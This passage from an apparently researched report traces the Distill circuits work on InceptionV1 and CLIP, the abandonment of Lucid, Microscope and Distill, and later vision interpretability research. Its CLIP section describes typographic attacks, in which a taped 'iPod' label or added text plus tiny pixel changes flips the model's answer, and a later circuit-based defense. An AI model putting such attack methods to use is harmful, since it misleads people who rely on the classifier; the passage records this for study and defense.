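The researchers used the same generated pictures, photographs and artificial patterns as for curves. They then examined the weights from the previous layer and found that the same two groups of neurons feed all of the detectors. To test this impression, they approximated the weights with a technique called non-negative matrix factorization:

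W[i, x, y] ≈ hᵢ · H[x, y] + lᵢ · L[x, y]

W[i, x, y] is the weight from neuron i at position (x, y) to the detector. The non-negative numbers hᵢ and lᵢ measure how strongly the neuron belongs to each of two groups, and H and L are maps of where each group excites or inhibits the detector. One group responded to fine patterns in general and the other to coarse ones, and the two maps were nearly opposite. A detector therefore adds up evidence of fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other, and subtracts evidence of the opposite arrangement.

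Later neurons mainly use this information to find the edges of objects. Of the 20 neurons in 3b with the strongest connections to the detectors, eight help to detect boundaries. Many of them respond whichever side is blurred. For example, a vertical boundary detector responds to a change across a vertical line in either direction, and combines this with evidence from ordinary edges and colour contrast.

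### Rotated copies, branches and bands

Families like these made it much easier to read weights. The group called them equivariant because rotating the image moves the activity from one neuron to another that detects the same thing at a different angle. The network learned these rotated copies itself, whereas the designers of convolutional networks build in the copies at different positions.

The symmetry shows up in the weights in several ways. In the curve circuit, one family of rotated copies feeds another, so the grids of weights rotate along with the neurons. High-low frequency detectors form a rotated family built from parts that have no particular angle. The dog-head circuit does the opposite, combining a mirrored pair into a neuron that responds to heads facing either way. Over three layers, InceptionV1 keeps separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads, each inhibiting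 the other, and then combines them. Olah and colleagues had not expected training to produce this, since a neuron that detected eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement would have been much simpler.

The group also tested a prediction of this account of the dog-head circuit by editing the network. When they removed the detector for a right-facing head and neck, the network misclassified animals that faced right, as Olah showed in his talk.

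Other articles in the thread looked at structure on a larger scale. Some layers of InceptionV1 split into parallel branches, which cannot use one another's results until they rejoin. According to the newsletter Dynamically Typed's summary of a 2021 article by Voss and colleagues, all 30 curve-related features in layer 3b are in one of its four branches. The researchers called this branch specialization and suspected that a feedback loop during training causes it. In this loop, a branch that happens to start with line detectors becomes a good place for curve detectors to form, which makes more line detectors useful there. The thread's final article investigated weight banding, which Distill describes as horizontal bands in the last-layer weights of common image networks.

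### Do other networks contain the same features?

Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in every non-trivial image network they examined carefully, including AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. They also found simple features of this kind in networks trained to recognise scenes in the Places365 photograph collection. They were cautious about what this proved, because two neurons in different networks can respond to mostly the same images and still detect different things, such as fur in one and a dog's body in the other. A proper test would require finding the same features across several layers of several networks, and then showing that similar weights connect them.

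Schubert and colleagues found high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, always between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. When they factorized the weights in AlexNet, ResNetV2-50 and InceptionV3, they obtained the same fine and coarse components as in InceptionV1.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) traced a curve feature in a vision transformer, a very different type of network from InceptionV1. It found that line detectors combine into curve detectors, which then combine with other lines into more complex ones. This order of construction resembles the one in InceptionV1, which supports universality for circuits as well as features. But curves and changes in frequency are simple features from early layers. In 2020, the group had left open whether these were typical or exceptional, and more examples of the same kind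 cannot settle that question.

### Neurons for concepts in CLIP

In 2021 Gabriel Goh and other OpenAI researchers applied the tools to CLIP, a model the company had trained on captioned images. CLIP has one network for images and another for text. Each turns its input into a list of numbers, and training makes the list for an image resemble the list for its caption. The researchers studied the image network with feature visualization and dataset examples, as Shah recounts in the Alignment Newsletter.

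Researchers found neurons that respond to a concept in several forms, which they called multimodal neurons. One responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and an image of the written word "spider". It also responds to other characters from the same comics and films. Another responds to words of thanks in English, French, German and Spanish. Some neurons link concepts in ways that reflect stereotypes. A neuron for immigration responds to Latin America, and one for terrorism responds to the Middle East.

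Because written words excite the same neurons as pictures, a label can change CLIP's answer. When the researchers taped a paper label reading "iPod" to a Granny Smith apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod with near certainty. They called this a typographic attack. Shah objected that the test makes CLIP choose a single caption for an image containing both an apple and the word "iPod", so the answer doesn't show that CLIP failed to detect the apple. A reader, Gwern Branwen, then pointed him to demonstrations that better-worded captions greatly reduce the error.

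Text could also improve CLIP's accuracy, which rose from 87.37% to 100% when Stanislav Fort added the correct handwritten label to every image in the CIFAR-10 test set. He could then change CLIP's answer with pixel changes too small to see, restore it with a new label, and keep alternating between the two. The latest change always determined the answer.

CLIP could often identify a photograph as taken in San Francisco, and sometimes identify the part of the city, but the researchers found neither a San Francisco neuron nor an obvious combination of neurons, such as "California" plus "city".

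### What the tools sped up

The CLIP study and the discovery of high-low frequency detectors both depended heavily on generated pictures and photographs. When OpenAI announced Microscope, it gave those detectors as an example of the unexpected features that quick lookups had helped it find. A researcher who had to guess what a neuron detects before testing it would probably never have thought of these detectors.

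According to *Curve Detectors*, the tools gave the group a correct basic understanding of curve neurons at first glance. The group expected to finish studying the whole family in a week, but it took months. Some of that time went into labelling images by hand, and some into developing new methods for other neurons. The article defended the effort by pointing out that Microscope already showed within seconds what a neuron responds to, and that weights would follow "soon". Even with the weights on screen, people would still have had to group the neurons into families, recognise the pattern in each grid and decide which small weights to ignore.

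Few people did this work. In 2020 the thread's chat channel had more than 300 members, of whom Olah counted about 20 as active participants and about ten as researchers working on circuits projects. The group also used tools beyond the public ones. For example, many of the curve experiments relied on distributed computing infrastructure that Schubert built.

### Neurons with several meanings

Reading weights in this way requires each neuron to have one meaning, but polysemantic neurons have several. *Feature Visualization* described an example in 2017: neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues concluded from the generated pictures that it responds to a cat's eyes and whiskers, to furry legs and to the shiny fronts of cars, rather than to some subtle feature that cats and cars share.

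The number of possible explanations for a weight grows quickly with the number of meanings each neuron has. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the weight between them has 25 possible explanations, too many to consider individually. In the curve circuit, a positive weight between two neurons usually had only one explanation.

Polysemantic neurons did not seem to be an accident of training. InceptionV1 has a neuron in mixed4c that detects only cars, yet the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. The researchers suggested that this saves neurons and works because cars and dogs rarely appear in the same image. They called this idea superposition. They hoped to "unfold" a network into neurons with one meaning each, or to train networks without polysemantic neurons. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* later separated some of the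 polysemantic neurons in the early layers with sparse autoencoders.

In his 2020 talk, Olah listed what the group still didn't know about these neurons, including how common they are and whether anyone could detect them without inspecting each one by eye. He also asked whether a network might contain features that are only ever a small part of many neurons. Such features would not show up in a catalogue like Microscope, which has one page per neuron.

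## When and how did the tools stop being maintained?

Lucid's developers had largely stopped publishing new versions before the circuits thread began. Safety, a service that checks Python packages for security problems, lists 16 versions, ending with 0.3.8 on 20 December 2018. Snyk, a similar service, lists 17, the last of which, 0.3.10, came out on 19 March 2021. Between those two releases, the group published activation atlases, launched Microscope and traced the curve circuit. The developers could still have changed the code in the repository during that time, but anyone who installed Lucid in the usual way got the same library for more than two years.

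The 2021 release of *Lucid* added the CLIP model and some minor fixes. The developer who published it wrote in the release note that it was "mostly just to establish our systems are set up for publishing new releases", which suggests that they expected to publish more.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 December 2018 | Lucid 0.3.8, the last release for over two years |
| April 2020 | OpenAI launches Microscope |
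| 21 May 2020 | First release of Lucent, a version of Lucid for PyTorch |
| 19 March 2021 | Lucid 0.3.10, the final release |
| 1 May 2021 | Lucent 0.1.8, its most recent packaged release |
| 2 July 2021 | Distill's editors announce a hiatus |
| August 2022 | Google's free notebook service drops TensorFlow 1 |
| 6 December 2022 | The same service moves to Python 3.8, which TensorFlow 1 does not support |
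| 6 February 2023 | Last push (upload of changes) to Lucid's repository |
| 10 April 2024 | Lucid's owner archives the repository |

The owners of a piece of software may stop updating it, it may stop running on current systems, its host may take it offline, or nobody may be left to answer questions. These can happen years apart, or not at all. Lucid's notebooks kept running for well over a year after the last release, and PyPI, the main index of Python packages, still offers the files for download on its *lucid 0.3.10* page.

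### The break between TensorFlow 1 and 2

In September 2019 Google released TensorFlow 2, which differed greatly from TensorFlow 1, the version Lucid used. A TensorFlow 1 program describes a whole calculation before running it, whereas a TensorFlow 2 program normally runs each step as it reaches it. Many functions were also removed or moved, according to TensorFlow's migration guide. One removal was tf.contrib, a collection of add-ons that included Slim, a library that a lot of older code used for building networks. TensorFlow's developers told users to install Slim separately.

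Some code could fail even though every function it called still existed. This made-up program stores a note about a grey two-pixel image:

```python
import tensorflow as tf

image = tf.constant([0.5, 0.5])
notes = {image: "middle grey"}
```

In TensorFlow 1, the last line works because Python treats every object like the image as distinct, whatever numbers it holds, and so can use the image as a label for the note. TensorFlow 2 compares the numbers instead, and its developers stopped allowing these objects as labels. The last line now produces an error unless the programmer replaces `image` with `image.ref()`. Each fix takes seconds, but someone has to find every affected line.

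Lucid's developers did not update it to TensorFlow 2. They put a notice at the top of the README, the project's introductory page: "We're not currently supporting tensorflow 2!" Below it they gave a workaround for Colab, Google's free service for running notebooks in a browser. Colab had made TensorFlow 2 its default, but users could type `%tensorflow_version 1.x` at the start of a notebook to use TensorFlow 1.

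Lucid's installation process made the problem harder to spot. An installer normally reads a list of the other packages a library needs and fetches suitable versions. Lucid's developers had left TensorFlow off the list because it came in separate packages for computers with and without a GPU, and naming either one could conflict with what a user already had. They advised people to use whichever TensorFlow was on their machine. The installer could therefore put Lucid next to TensorFlow 2 without a warning, and the user would only learn of the incompatibility from a later error message.

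Converting the library would have taken work, but there was help available. TensorFlow supplied a script that made many of the changes automatically, with a warning that it could not make code fully compatible. There was also a compatibility mode. A copy of the official guide on notebook.community explains that old code could run unmodified in TensorFlow 2.0, apart from anything that used contrib, if the programmer replaced the usual import with two lines:

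```python
import tensorflow.compat.v1 as tf
tf.disable_v2_behavior()
```

A maintainer would still have had to deal with contrib and then test the models and notebooks. This work had little urgency until Google withdrew the Colab workaround.

### How the notebooks stopped running

Lucid can stop working even if its own files don't change, because replacing other software it depends on can break it. It calls functions in TensorFlow, which needs a compatible version of Python and, to use a GPU, matching versions of Nvidia's CUDA and cuDNN software. The owner of a private computer decides when to replace this software, but Google replaces it for everyone on Colab.

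This was the drawback of notebooks that needed no installation. For example, Lucid's developers recommended Colab as the easiest way to use their activation atlas notebook. The notebook's first lines install Lucid and then import TensorFlow without specifying a version. In January 2021, a user reported that a related notebook, which collects the activations for an atlas, failed outside Colab. That report is still open on Lucid's GitHub issues page.

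In a request to update a different project, italocampos quoted a Colab warning that support for TensorFlow 1 would end on 1 August 2022. Google Colab's *Release notes* (2025) record the removal under 11 August, but users encountered it sooner. Shawn (2022) wrote on the programming site Stack Overflow that the version command had worked a couple of days earlier and now failed. By 3 August another user had reported the same problem.

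The replies to Shawn show how the repair became more difficult over the following months:

1. In early August, users found that they could install TensorFlow 1.15 by hand. The ordinary package made Colab much slower, but the GPU package solved that.
2. On 6 December, Google moved Colab from Python 3.7 to Python 3.8, for which there was no TensorFlow 1. Ten days later, a user who tried the August solution found that the installer offered nothing older than TensorFlow 2.2.
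3. By 21 December, users had a new solution, which was to install an older Python inside Colab and then put TensorFlow 1.15 on top of it. Some also had to install an older cuDNN.

The old Python version remained available as a fallback until mid-December. Google Colab then moved to Python 3.9 in March 2023, 3.10 in May 2023, 3.11 in April 2025 and 3.12 in August 2025. An experienced user can still build an environment with the old versions, on Colab or elsewhere. But the notebooks had attracted readers by letting them click a link and make a picture of a neuron, and few casual readers will replace a computer's Python installation to do that.

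Google's decision affected a lot of research code besides Lucid. One person who answered Shawn had hit the same error with StyleGAN2-ADA, an image generator that supported only TensorFlow 1. Another complained that restructuring large codebases for TensorFlow 2 took money and engineering work. Projects with active maintainers could make the change, but those without them stopped working on Colab at about the same time.

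### From the last push to the archive

On 26 January 2023, a volunteer with the username ercaronte proposed changes to Lucid that would have converted the library to TensorFlow 2 and made it work on Colab again. The maintainers never accepted the proposal, which is still open on GitHub as pull request 305.

The last push to the repository came eleven days later, on 6 February 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms. This date probably makes Lucid look more active than it was, because GitHub counts a push to any branch, including drafts that never become part of the main code. When Lucid's final release was four years old, Snyk's page for *Lucid* listed the last commit, or recorded change, as four years old too. If that is right, the main code had not changed since about 2021.

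The TensorFlow project, which owns Lucid's repository, made it read-only by archiving it on 10 April 2024. People can still read, download and copy the code to their own accounts, but they can no longer report problems, comment on old reports or propose changes. Discussion there had already mostly died out. The most recent report still open dates from November 2023, when an account called CodeSmileBot flagged a line that did not state its data types explicitly.

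Lucid had 85 open issues in January 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms. That figure evidently includes pull requests, because Snyk lists 76 issues and 9 pull requests. Snyk also lists 40 contributors over Lucid's lifetime but only one maintainer for the published package.

People stayed interested in the library longer than its developers did. Ecosyste.ms' 2024 record for *tensorflow / lucid* lists 4,615 stars, and the count later rose to 4,702. More than four years after the last release, the package record for *Lucid* listed 398 downloads in a month and 126 dependent code repositories. These figures are hard to interpret because automated systems also download packages, starring a repository takes little effort, and a repository can depend on Lucid even if nobody has run it for years.

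The number of forks, or copies in other accounts, is even weaker evidence that Lucid was still maintained. Lucid had 656 forks in January 2025, including one that belongs to OpenAI. Ecosyste.ms' *openai/lucid* record shows that the company made its copy on 4 February 2019 and had pushed no changes to it by September 2024.

### Microscope's missing history

Microscope's decline is harder to date than Lucid's because a website, unlike a public code repository, normally doesn't show visitors a dated record of its changes. When OpenAI launched the site in April 2020, it planned to add "other models and techniques in the coming months", but it did not name them or commit to a schedule. It added CLIP's neurons to the site in March 2021, when it published its study of that model. Lucid's final release, which added CLIP, came out the same month.

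Lucid's notebooks needed TensorFlow to run, but the finished pictures on Microscope were ordinary image files, which a browser could display even if nobody could still run the program that made them. OpenAI had generated the pictures with Lucid, so adding new ones would have meant maintaining an old TensorFlow installation or switching to different software.

### Why Distill's editors stopped

On 2 July 2021 Distill (2021) announced a one-year break that its editors might extend indefinitely. Two members of the circuits group, Olah and Cammarata, drafted the notice with Sam Greydanus and Janelle Tam. They gave several reasons, and burnout was the most immediate. The editors were volunteers with other jobs, and some early articles had each taken them more than 50 hours of work on other people's diagrams and prose. As they tired, reviews became slower and more like those of an ordinary journal.

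Distill's editors had also come to think that a journal was the wrong structure for their work. They spent most of their effort mentoring authors, but an editor who had coached an author for weeks then had to decide whether to reject the article. Their help also often came too late, because the author had already settled the article's foundations. Some editors contributed enough to be co-authors, but accepting co-authorship would have compromised their independence. The editors also wrote a fair share of Distill's articles, which critics saw as self-promotion. To avoid this impression, Distill held back several editors' articles that it thought readers would have valued.

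Distill's editors no longer believed in its original purpose, which was to get institutions to take interactive articles more seriously by publishing them in a proper journal. After four years they concluded that open-minded institutions would accept good work wherever it appeared, and that conservative ones would not change their minds. The real obstacle was the enormous effort and unusual combination of scientific and design skills that such articles required. The editors recommended that authors publish on their own websites, using Distill's free template. They considered handing the journal to someone else but felt protective of its character, and they worried that running Distill half-heartedly might discourage others from starting something better.

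None of these reasons concerns image networks. Under the notice, papers already under review could go ahead and authors could keep adding to published threads, including circuits, but the circuits thread stayed at nine articles. People who wanted help had also relied on Distill, because *Lucid*'s developers directed anyone interested in the project to a channel in the journal's chat workspace. Lucent's developers sent people there too, and to a second channel for circuits.

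Distill's break became permanent in practice. Its home page now describes it as a journal that operated from 2016 to 2021 and is on "indefinite hiatus". The articles remain online as static pages, so the server sends the same files to every reader and the interactive diagrams run in the reader's browser. Browser makers try hard to keep old web pages working, so an unmaintained article can last much longer than an unmaintained Python library. A reader can still study the curve detectors in Distill, but may be unable to run the notebooks that accompany the earlier articles.

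### Ports and replacements

Lucent was the most direct replacement for Lucid. Lim Swee Kiat adapted Lucid's code for PyTorch, so that it no longer needed TensorFlow. Lucent's developers had no connection with Lucid's team or with OpenAI, although they wrote that they "would love to" have one. They described their code as "pre-alpha", a very early stage of development. They also recreated several of Lucid's notebooks for Colab.

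piwheels' *torch-lucent* page, on a site that prepares Python packages for the Raspberry Pi computer, lists nine releases. The first three came out on 21 May 2020, a little over a month after Microscope's launch, and the last on 1 May 2021. Lucent therefore stopped getting packaged releases only six weeks after Lucid did, though it did not face the same TensorFlow problem. A small library may simply need few updates once it works, but the coincidence makes it unlikely that TensorFlow alone explains why development slowed.

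Work on Lucent continued outside those releases. In *Welcome to Lucent's documentation!*, Lieberum credits Lim with the original adaptation and describes the project as under active development. Users install this version from Lieberum's repository. It works with the image networks in torchvision, PyTorch's standard collection, and has a graphical interface, which is described in the documentation as unfinished. Users can choose a network, pick a layer from a menu and generate pictures of its features, or upload their own network.

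Moving to torchvision makes it harder to compare results. Lucid's tutorial visualises neuron 476 in the layer "mixed4a", while Lieberum's uses neuron 476 in "inception4a", the corresponding layer of torchvision's GoogLeNet. The two networks share an architecture but have different weights, so they need not have the same detector at the same position. Anyone checking a claim in the circuits thread has to load the exact network that the thread studied. The original Lucent includes its own InceptionV1 for such checks and keeps Lucid's layer names.

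Other programmers repaired the TensorFlow version. The developer of one fork on GitHub changed the code to support TensorFlow 2, explaining that Colab no longer accepted the command for version 1. The fork covers the original notebooks, including those for activation atlases and 3D textures. Someone outside the original team could therefore do the conversion, which ercaronte had also offered to do. However, links in old articles lead to Google's archived repository, so readers have to know that a working copy exists before they search for one. An earlier package, lucid2, seems not to have been developed further. piwheels' *lucid2* page lists a single release, from September 2020, with a description that is the same as Lucid's and doesn't mention TensorFlow 2.

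Developers also worked on feature visualization in broader libraries. Contributors to Captum, a general interpretability library for PyTorch, began work on a module for it. For Keras, TensorFlow's simpler interface for building networks, *tf-keras-vis* (Kubota, 2024) offers the same method under the name activation maximization, alongside other visualization methods. Kubota released version 0.8.8 on 17 April 2024, a week after Google archived Lucid. DeepDream and style transfer were still planned additions.

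## Did research on the insides of vision models really stall?

People who say that work on vision models declined don't always mean the same work. The articles that analyzed InceptionV1 neuron by neuron nearly stopped after 2021. Circuits research on other vision models continued at a small scale, and the wider effort to explain how vision models reach their answers shows no sign of having shrunk.

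### New work on InceptionV1

ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning papers, lists 21 Distill articles that Olah wrote or co-wrote, including four of the circuits thread's articles from 2020 and five from 2021. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of how AI researchers have used the word "mechanistic", dates the thread from March 2020 to April 2021. Distill's introduction to the thread still includes the words "expect more articles".

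| Year | Articles in the circuits thread | Olah's other Distill articles on vision models | Later papers with new results on InceptionV1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0 | 2 | – |
| 2019 | 0 | 1 | – |
| 2020 | 4 | 1 | – |
| 2021 | 5 | 1 | – |
| 2022 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| 2023 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| 2024 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2025 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2026 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column is a minimum because it covers only papers on the thread's questions. It leaves out blog posts, as well as papers that used InceptionV1 as one of several test networks.

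Liv Gorton wrote both 2024 papers. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* came out in June, a little over three years after the thread's last article, and the other paper examined mixed5b, a layer near the end of the network. In 2025, Matthew Bozoukov returned to branch specialization in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*. He concluded that understanding the network on a larger scale would require labelling features automatically and displaying all of them at once. In 2026, *Structuring Sparsity* explained an observation from 2020, that some families of curve neurons repeat their response after half a turn instead of a full one. According to the paper, the network's code for a curve's angle includes a second wave that repeats twice per turn, and these neurons respond to that wave.

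Researchers did return to InceptionV1, but they studied particular features and layers. None of these papers resumed the thread's original plan of going through the network neuron by neuron. Distill's citation for the thread names only nine participants. One of them, Lim Swee Kiat, created Lucent and co-wrote an article on visualizing weights.

### Circuits in other vision models

No one seems to have published a year-by-year count of circuits papers on vision models. Counting citations to *Zoom In* would be a poor substitute, because researchers who study language models also cite it as the origin of the idea of circuits.

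Workshop programmes give a rough measure of research activity over the last two years. In June 2025 CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, hosted a workshop called Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision. In their proposal on the funding site Manifund, *the first workshop on mechanistic interpretability for vision*, the organisers said they knew of no earlier workshop on the subject at a vision conference. The workshop's published proceedings, CVF's *Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision* (2025), and those of its 2026 successor, CVF's *How Do Vision Models Work?* (2026), each contain 11 papers.

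The equal numbers don't mean that circuits research held steady. According to CVPR's *How Do Vision Models Work* page, the organisers of the second workshop deliberately widened its subject from mechanistic analysis to any scientific study of how vision models learn and represent things. Judging by their titles, at least three of the 2026 papers are about which parts of an image affected a model's answer, or how the image would have to change to get a different one. Bozoukov's paper was in the 2025 proceedings, and no title in the 2026 proceedings mentions InceptionV1. The count also misses papers from elsewhere. For example, CVF's *The 5th Explainable AI for Computer Vision (XAI4CV) Workshop* (2026) includes a mechanistic analysis of image generators and a study that tries to replace a vision transformer's activations with more interpretable ones.

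Research on the insides of vision models didn't stop completely, although it had no dedicated workshop before 2025. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) mentions six later projects that built on the early circuits research. One pruned a network down to the part that preserves a chosen feature, and another separated polysemantic neurons into circuits for individual concepts. Others mapped feature interactions across all layers or traced paths of influential neurons through vision transformers. These examples come from the paper's summary of related work, which isn't a full count.

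Most of this work identified neurons or features that matter for a task, without modelling the connections between them. Language model researchers had moved on to finding circuits made of connections, and Żukowska and colleagues adapted that approach to vision transformers. In a transformer, each component adds its output to a running total that later components take as input. A connection is therefore one component's contribution to another's input, and a program can replace that contribution without changing the rest of the input.

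To find the circuit for "zebra", the program needs a photograph of a zebra and a copy without it. In language, a researcher can often just swap a word. Here, software first has to cut out the animal and fill the hole with plausible background. The program then runs the network on both images and computes the input to each component v as a mixture:

input to v = Σ [ iₑ · rᵤ(x) + (1 − iₑ) · rᵤ(x̃) ], summed over all earlier components u

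Here x is the original photograph, x̃ is the copy, and rᵤ is the contribution of component u. The switch iₑ is 1 if the connection from u to v is in the circuit and 0 otherwise. Suppose component A contributes 3 to v when the zebra is present and 0 when it is absent, while component B contributes 1 in both cases. Replacing B's contribution leaves the total at 4, so that connection makes no difference here. Replacing A's lowers the total from 4 to 1, which is likely to affect the answer. The program tests connections one after another and drops those whose replacement barely changes the network's score for "zebra".

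The researchers call the remaining circuit faithful if the network performs almost as well with it as with all its connections:

M(E) − M(E_C) ≤ ε

M is a measure of performance such as accuracy, E is the full set of connections, E_C is the circuit, and ε is the loss the researcher accepts. If the full network recognises 90% of zebras and the circuit alone recognises 88%, the circuit is faithful at a tolerance of two percentage points. Żukowska and colleagues found faithful circuits with up to ten times fewer connections than those from earlier methods. They also found the circuit behind typographic attacks on CLIP, and could defend the model by suppressing the attack's signal in that circuit.

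This is circuits research on a vision model, and it is more automatic than anything in the Distill thread. The program finds a small set of connections that is enough to recognise a zebra, but a researcher would still have to work out what each component computes. The curve-detector study, by contrast, ended with an algorithm that Olah could write out by hand. Circuits research on vision models continued after 2021 if "circuit" covers both kinds of result, but much less of that work counts if a circuit requires a written-out algorithm.

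### What researchers said about the gap

In a January 2023 list of open problems, Neel Nanda wrote that very few people had worked on image circuits. He thought that, other things being equal, new effort should go to language models. He also warned that image models were outside his expertise and that his list might contain errors. His remark is good evidence that safety researchers saw little activity, but weaker evidence of a decline, since it describes a subject that had always been small.

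Later complaints mostly compare vision research with language research. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) describes circuit discovery as extensively studied in language models but still limited in vision. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) makes a similar point about sparse autoencoders. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu and colleagues, 2025) reports a "substantial gap" between researchers' understanding of language models and of models that combine text with images. For the combined models, extracting the circuit for a given task was still an open problem. The organisers of the 2025 workshop wrote that most interpretability research was shifting towards language models and that the vision community was smaller.

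These writers all had some reason to stress the gap, because each was introducing a method, a survey or a workshop meant to help fill it. But they agree with one another, and other sources also show the difference in scale. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno report in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* that a general workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025 drew more than 600 people. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) list eleven milestones in mechanistic interpretability from 2020 to 2023 in *Unboxing the Black Box*. *Zoom In*, one of the earliest, is the only one for which they name an image network as the model studied.

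However, vision's share of interpretability research could fall a long way even if the number of vision papers rose every year, because that share started high. In 2020, vision was the normal subject of machine-learning research, including interpretability. Saphra found that papers that year at ICML, another machine-learning conference, cited the vision conference CVPR over three times as often as any language-processing conference.

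### Research on explaining vision models

The available counts of research on explaining AI do not separate vision from other subjects. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched Web of Science, a database of academic publications, for "explainable artificial intelligence" and found 934 publications from 2022, 1,274 from 2023 and 1,963 from 2024. A search for "mechanistic interpretability" returned 3, 9 and 23 for the same years.

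Both searches missed relevant papers that used other words, and the second missed much more. Many early results in mechanistic interpretability appeared on blogs and forums, which such databases don't cover. The phrase is also used in other fields, such as biology, so a broader search brings in papers unrelated to neural networks. The use of both phrases grew rapidly, but these figures don't measure how much of it concerned images.

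Lin (2025), in *Vision Language Models*, assigned topics to 26,104 abstracts from CVPR, ICLR and NeurIPS, conferences where vision researchers publish, by searching for a prepared list of terms. He added 8,424 papers from 2022 to study trends. Interpretability's share of the total "rebounds after a dip" over 2022–2025, though he gives no yearly figures in the text. This is a share of all accepted papers, including those on language, and the search misses work described in unusual terms. Lin also found that papers on language models and models combining vision with language grew from 16% of abstracts in 2023 to 40% in 2025. As more vision research involves text, it becomes harder to say which papers are about a vision model.

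Workshops on explaining vision models have been held regularly since 2022. The dblp page *Explainable AI for Computer Vision Workshop (XAI4CV)* lists one every year from 2022 to 2025, and XAI4CV (2026) announced a fifth. A separate series, eXCV (2025), met at the vision conferences ECCV in 2024 and ICCV in 2025. A paper at the 2025 meeting proposed a new feature visualization method. None of these sources gives a comparable count for 2018 to 2021, so they don't show whether activity dipped when the circuits thread ended.

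### Labels for neurons

Academic researchers had been studying individual neurons in vision models since before Lucid came out. In 2017 David Bau and colleagues published Network Dissection, which labels neurons automatically. It uses images in which people have marked every object, part, material and colour, and compares the marked areas with those where a neuron fires strongly:

overlap = area where the neuron fires and the concept appears / area where either is true

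If a neuron fires on 60 squares of an image, a lamp covers 80, and 40 squares are in both, the overlap score is 40/100, or 0.4. The program calculates this score over a collection of images and gives the neuron the label that scores highest. Nobody has to inspect a picture of each neuron, as Olah's group did, but the program can only find concepts that someone has already marked, so it can't discover unexpected ones such as high-low frequency detectors.

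Researchers kept extending this approach after the circuits thread ended. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cites a 2020 method for describing neurons by combinations of concepts, CLIP-Dissect from 2023, and further work on neuron labels from 2024 and 2025. The workshop proposal also cites work by Evan Hernandez and colleagues, who generated descriptions of neurons in ordinary language in 2021, and by Amil Dravid and colleagues, who searched in 2023 for neurons shared by several different networks. Dravid's work bears directly on the thread's claim about universality.

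CLIP made labelling easier because a researcher can compare the activity inside its image network with the numbers it gives to pieces of text, and use the closest text as a label. CLIP-Dissect does this for neurons. In 2024 Yossi Gandelsman, Alexei Efros and Jacob Steinhardt did it for attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between image patches.

Their method collects a head's outputs for many images. It then searches a large bank of text descriptions for the one that accounts for the most variation in those outputs, and repeats the search on the variation that remains. The resulting short list of phrases characterises the head. Some heads, for example, deal mainly with shape and others with location. The method assumes that a head's output already lines up with CLIP's shared space for images and text. In a 12-layer vision transformer, Sonia Joseph, the lead author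 of *Prisma*, and her colleagues saw signs of this alignment only from about the ninth layer.

Researchers can use these methods to identify what a network's internal parts represent, which was the first half of the thread's programme. None of the methods lets them read an algorithm from the network's weights.

### Two communities

Whether this work counts as mechanistic interpretability depends on who is using the term. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four meanings, two technical and two cultural. The narrow technical meaning requires an account of cause and effect inside the network, while the broad one covers any research that describes a model's internals. The narrow cultural meaning covers only work from the community that grew up around Olah's articles and AI safety, while the broad one covers all interpretability research, especially on language models.

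Network Dissection and its successors are mechanistic interpretability in the broad technical sense of the term, and in that sense research on vision models never came close to stopping. The narrow cultural sense excludes them because of who wrote them. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that the community around the circuits thread "didn't stay in computer vision". Research on vision models almost disappeared from that community in 2021, while people at vision conferences kept publishing ways to label neurons.

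Joseph encountered both sides in 2024. She spent the summer studying vision models in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, then joined Meta's AI research laboratory, which is well known for its work on images and video. Most people she met at Meta were unfamiliar with mechanistic interpretability, though a few followed it closely and the laboratory had long done interpretability research of its own. She also noticed that labelling a model's parts with CLIP's text was becoming popular among vision researchers but was not prominent in mechanistic work on language models. She knew of no study connecting those labels to the patterns language researchers had found in attention heads. This is one person's impression of two institutions, but it is plausible because mechanistic interpretability researchers posted much of their work on forums, while vision researchers mostly wrote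 conference papers.

The boundary has since become less clear. The invited speakers at the 2025 workshop included Bau and Antonio Torralba, both from the Network Dissection tradition, and the organisers cited that method as an example of the field's work. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that money and social pressure had already encouraged language researchers to adopt the "mechanistic" label. If vision researchers did the same, some of the recent growth in mechanistic work on vision is the older kind of research under a new name.

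None of the available counts shows a fall in research on explaining vision models. Circuits research on these models has stayed small compared with that on language models, and nobody has measured whether it shrank after 2021. There is evidence, however, that work on InceptionV1 stalled. The thread's last Distill article on the network appeared in April 2021, other researchers apparently took about three years to return to its questions, and no published work has resumed the plan to explain the whole network.

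## Why did the researchers turn to language models?

Chris Olah left vision research because he wanted to make large AI systems safe, not because he had run out of questions about images. When he explained this in 2021, his main examples were language models. Some of his former colleagues at OpenAI also moved to language models, but separately and later.

### Who left and who stayed

Olah led OpenAI's interpretability team from 2018 until 2020, according to Fortune (2026), and then helped found Anthropic. Five of the circuits thread's nine articles and the study of CLIP therefore came out after he had left. He told Rob Wiblin that he had worked on the CLIP study while at OpenAI, so he had done at least some of this work before leaving. In the same interview, published in August 2021, he said that he had switched to language models "very recently".

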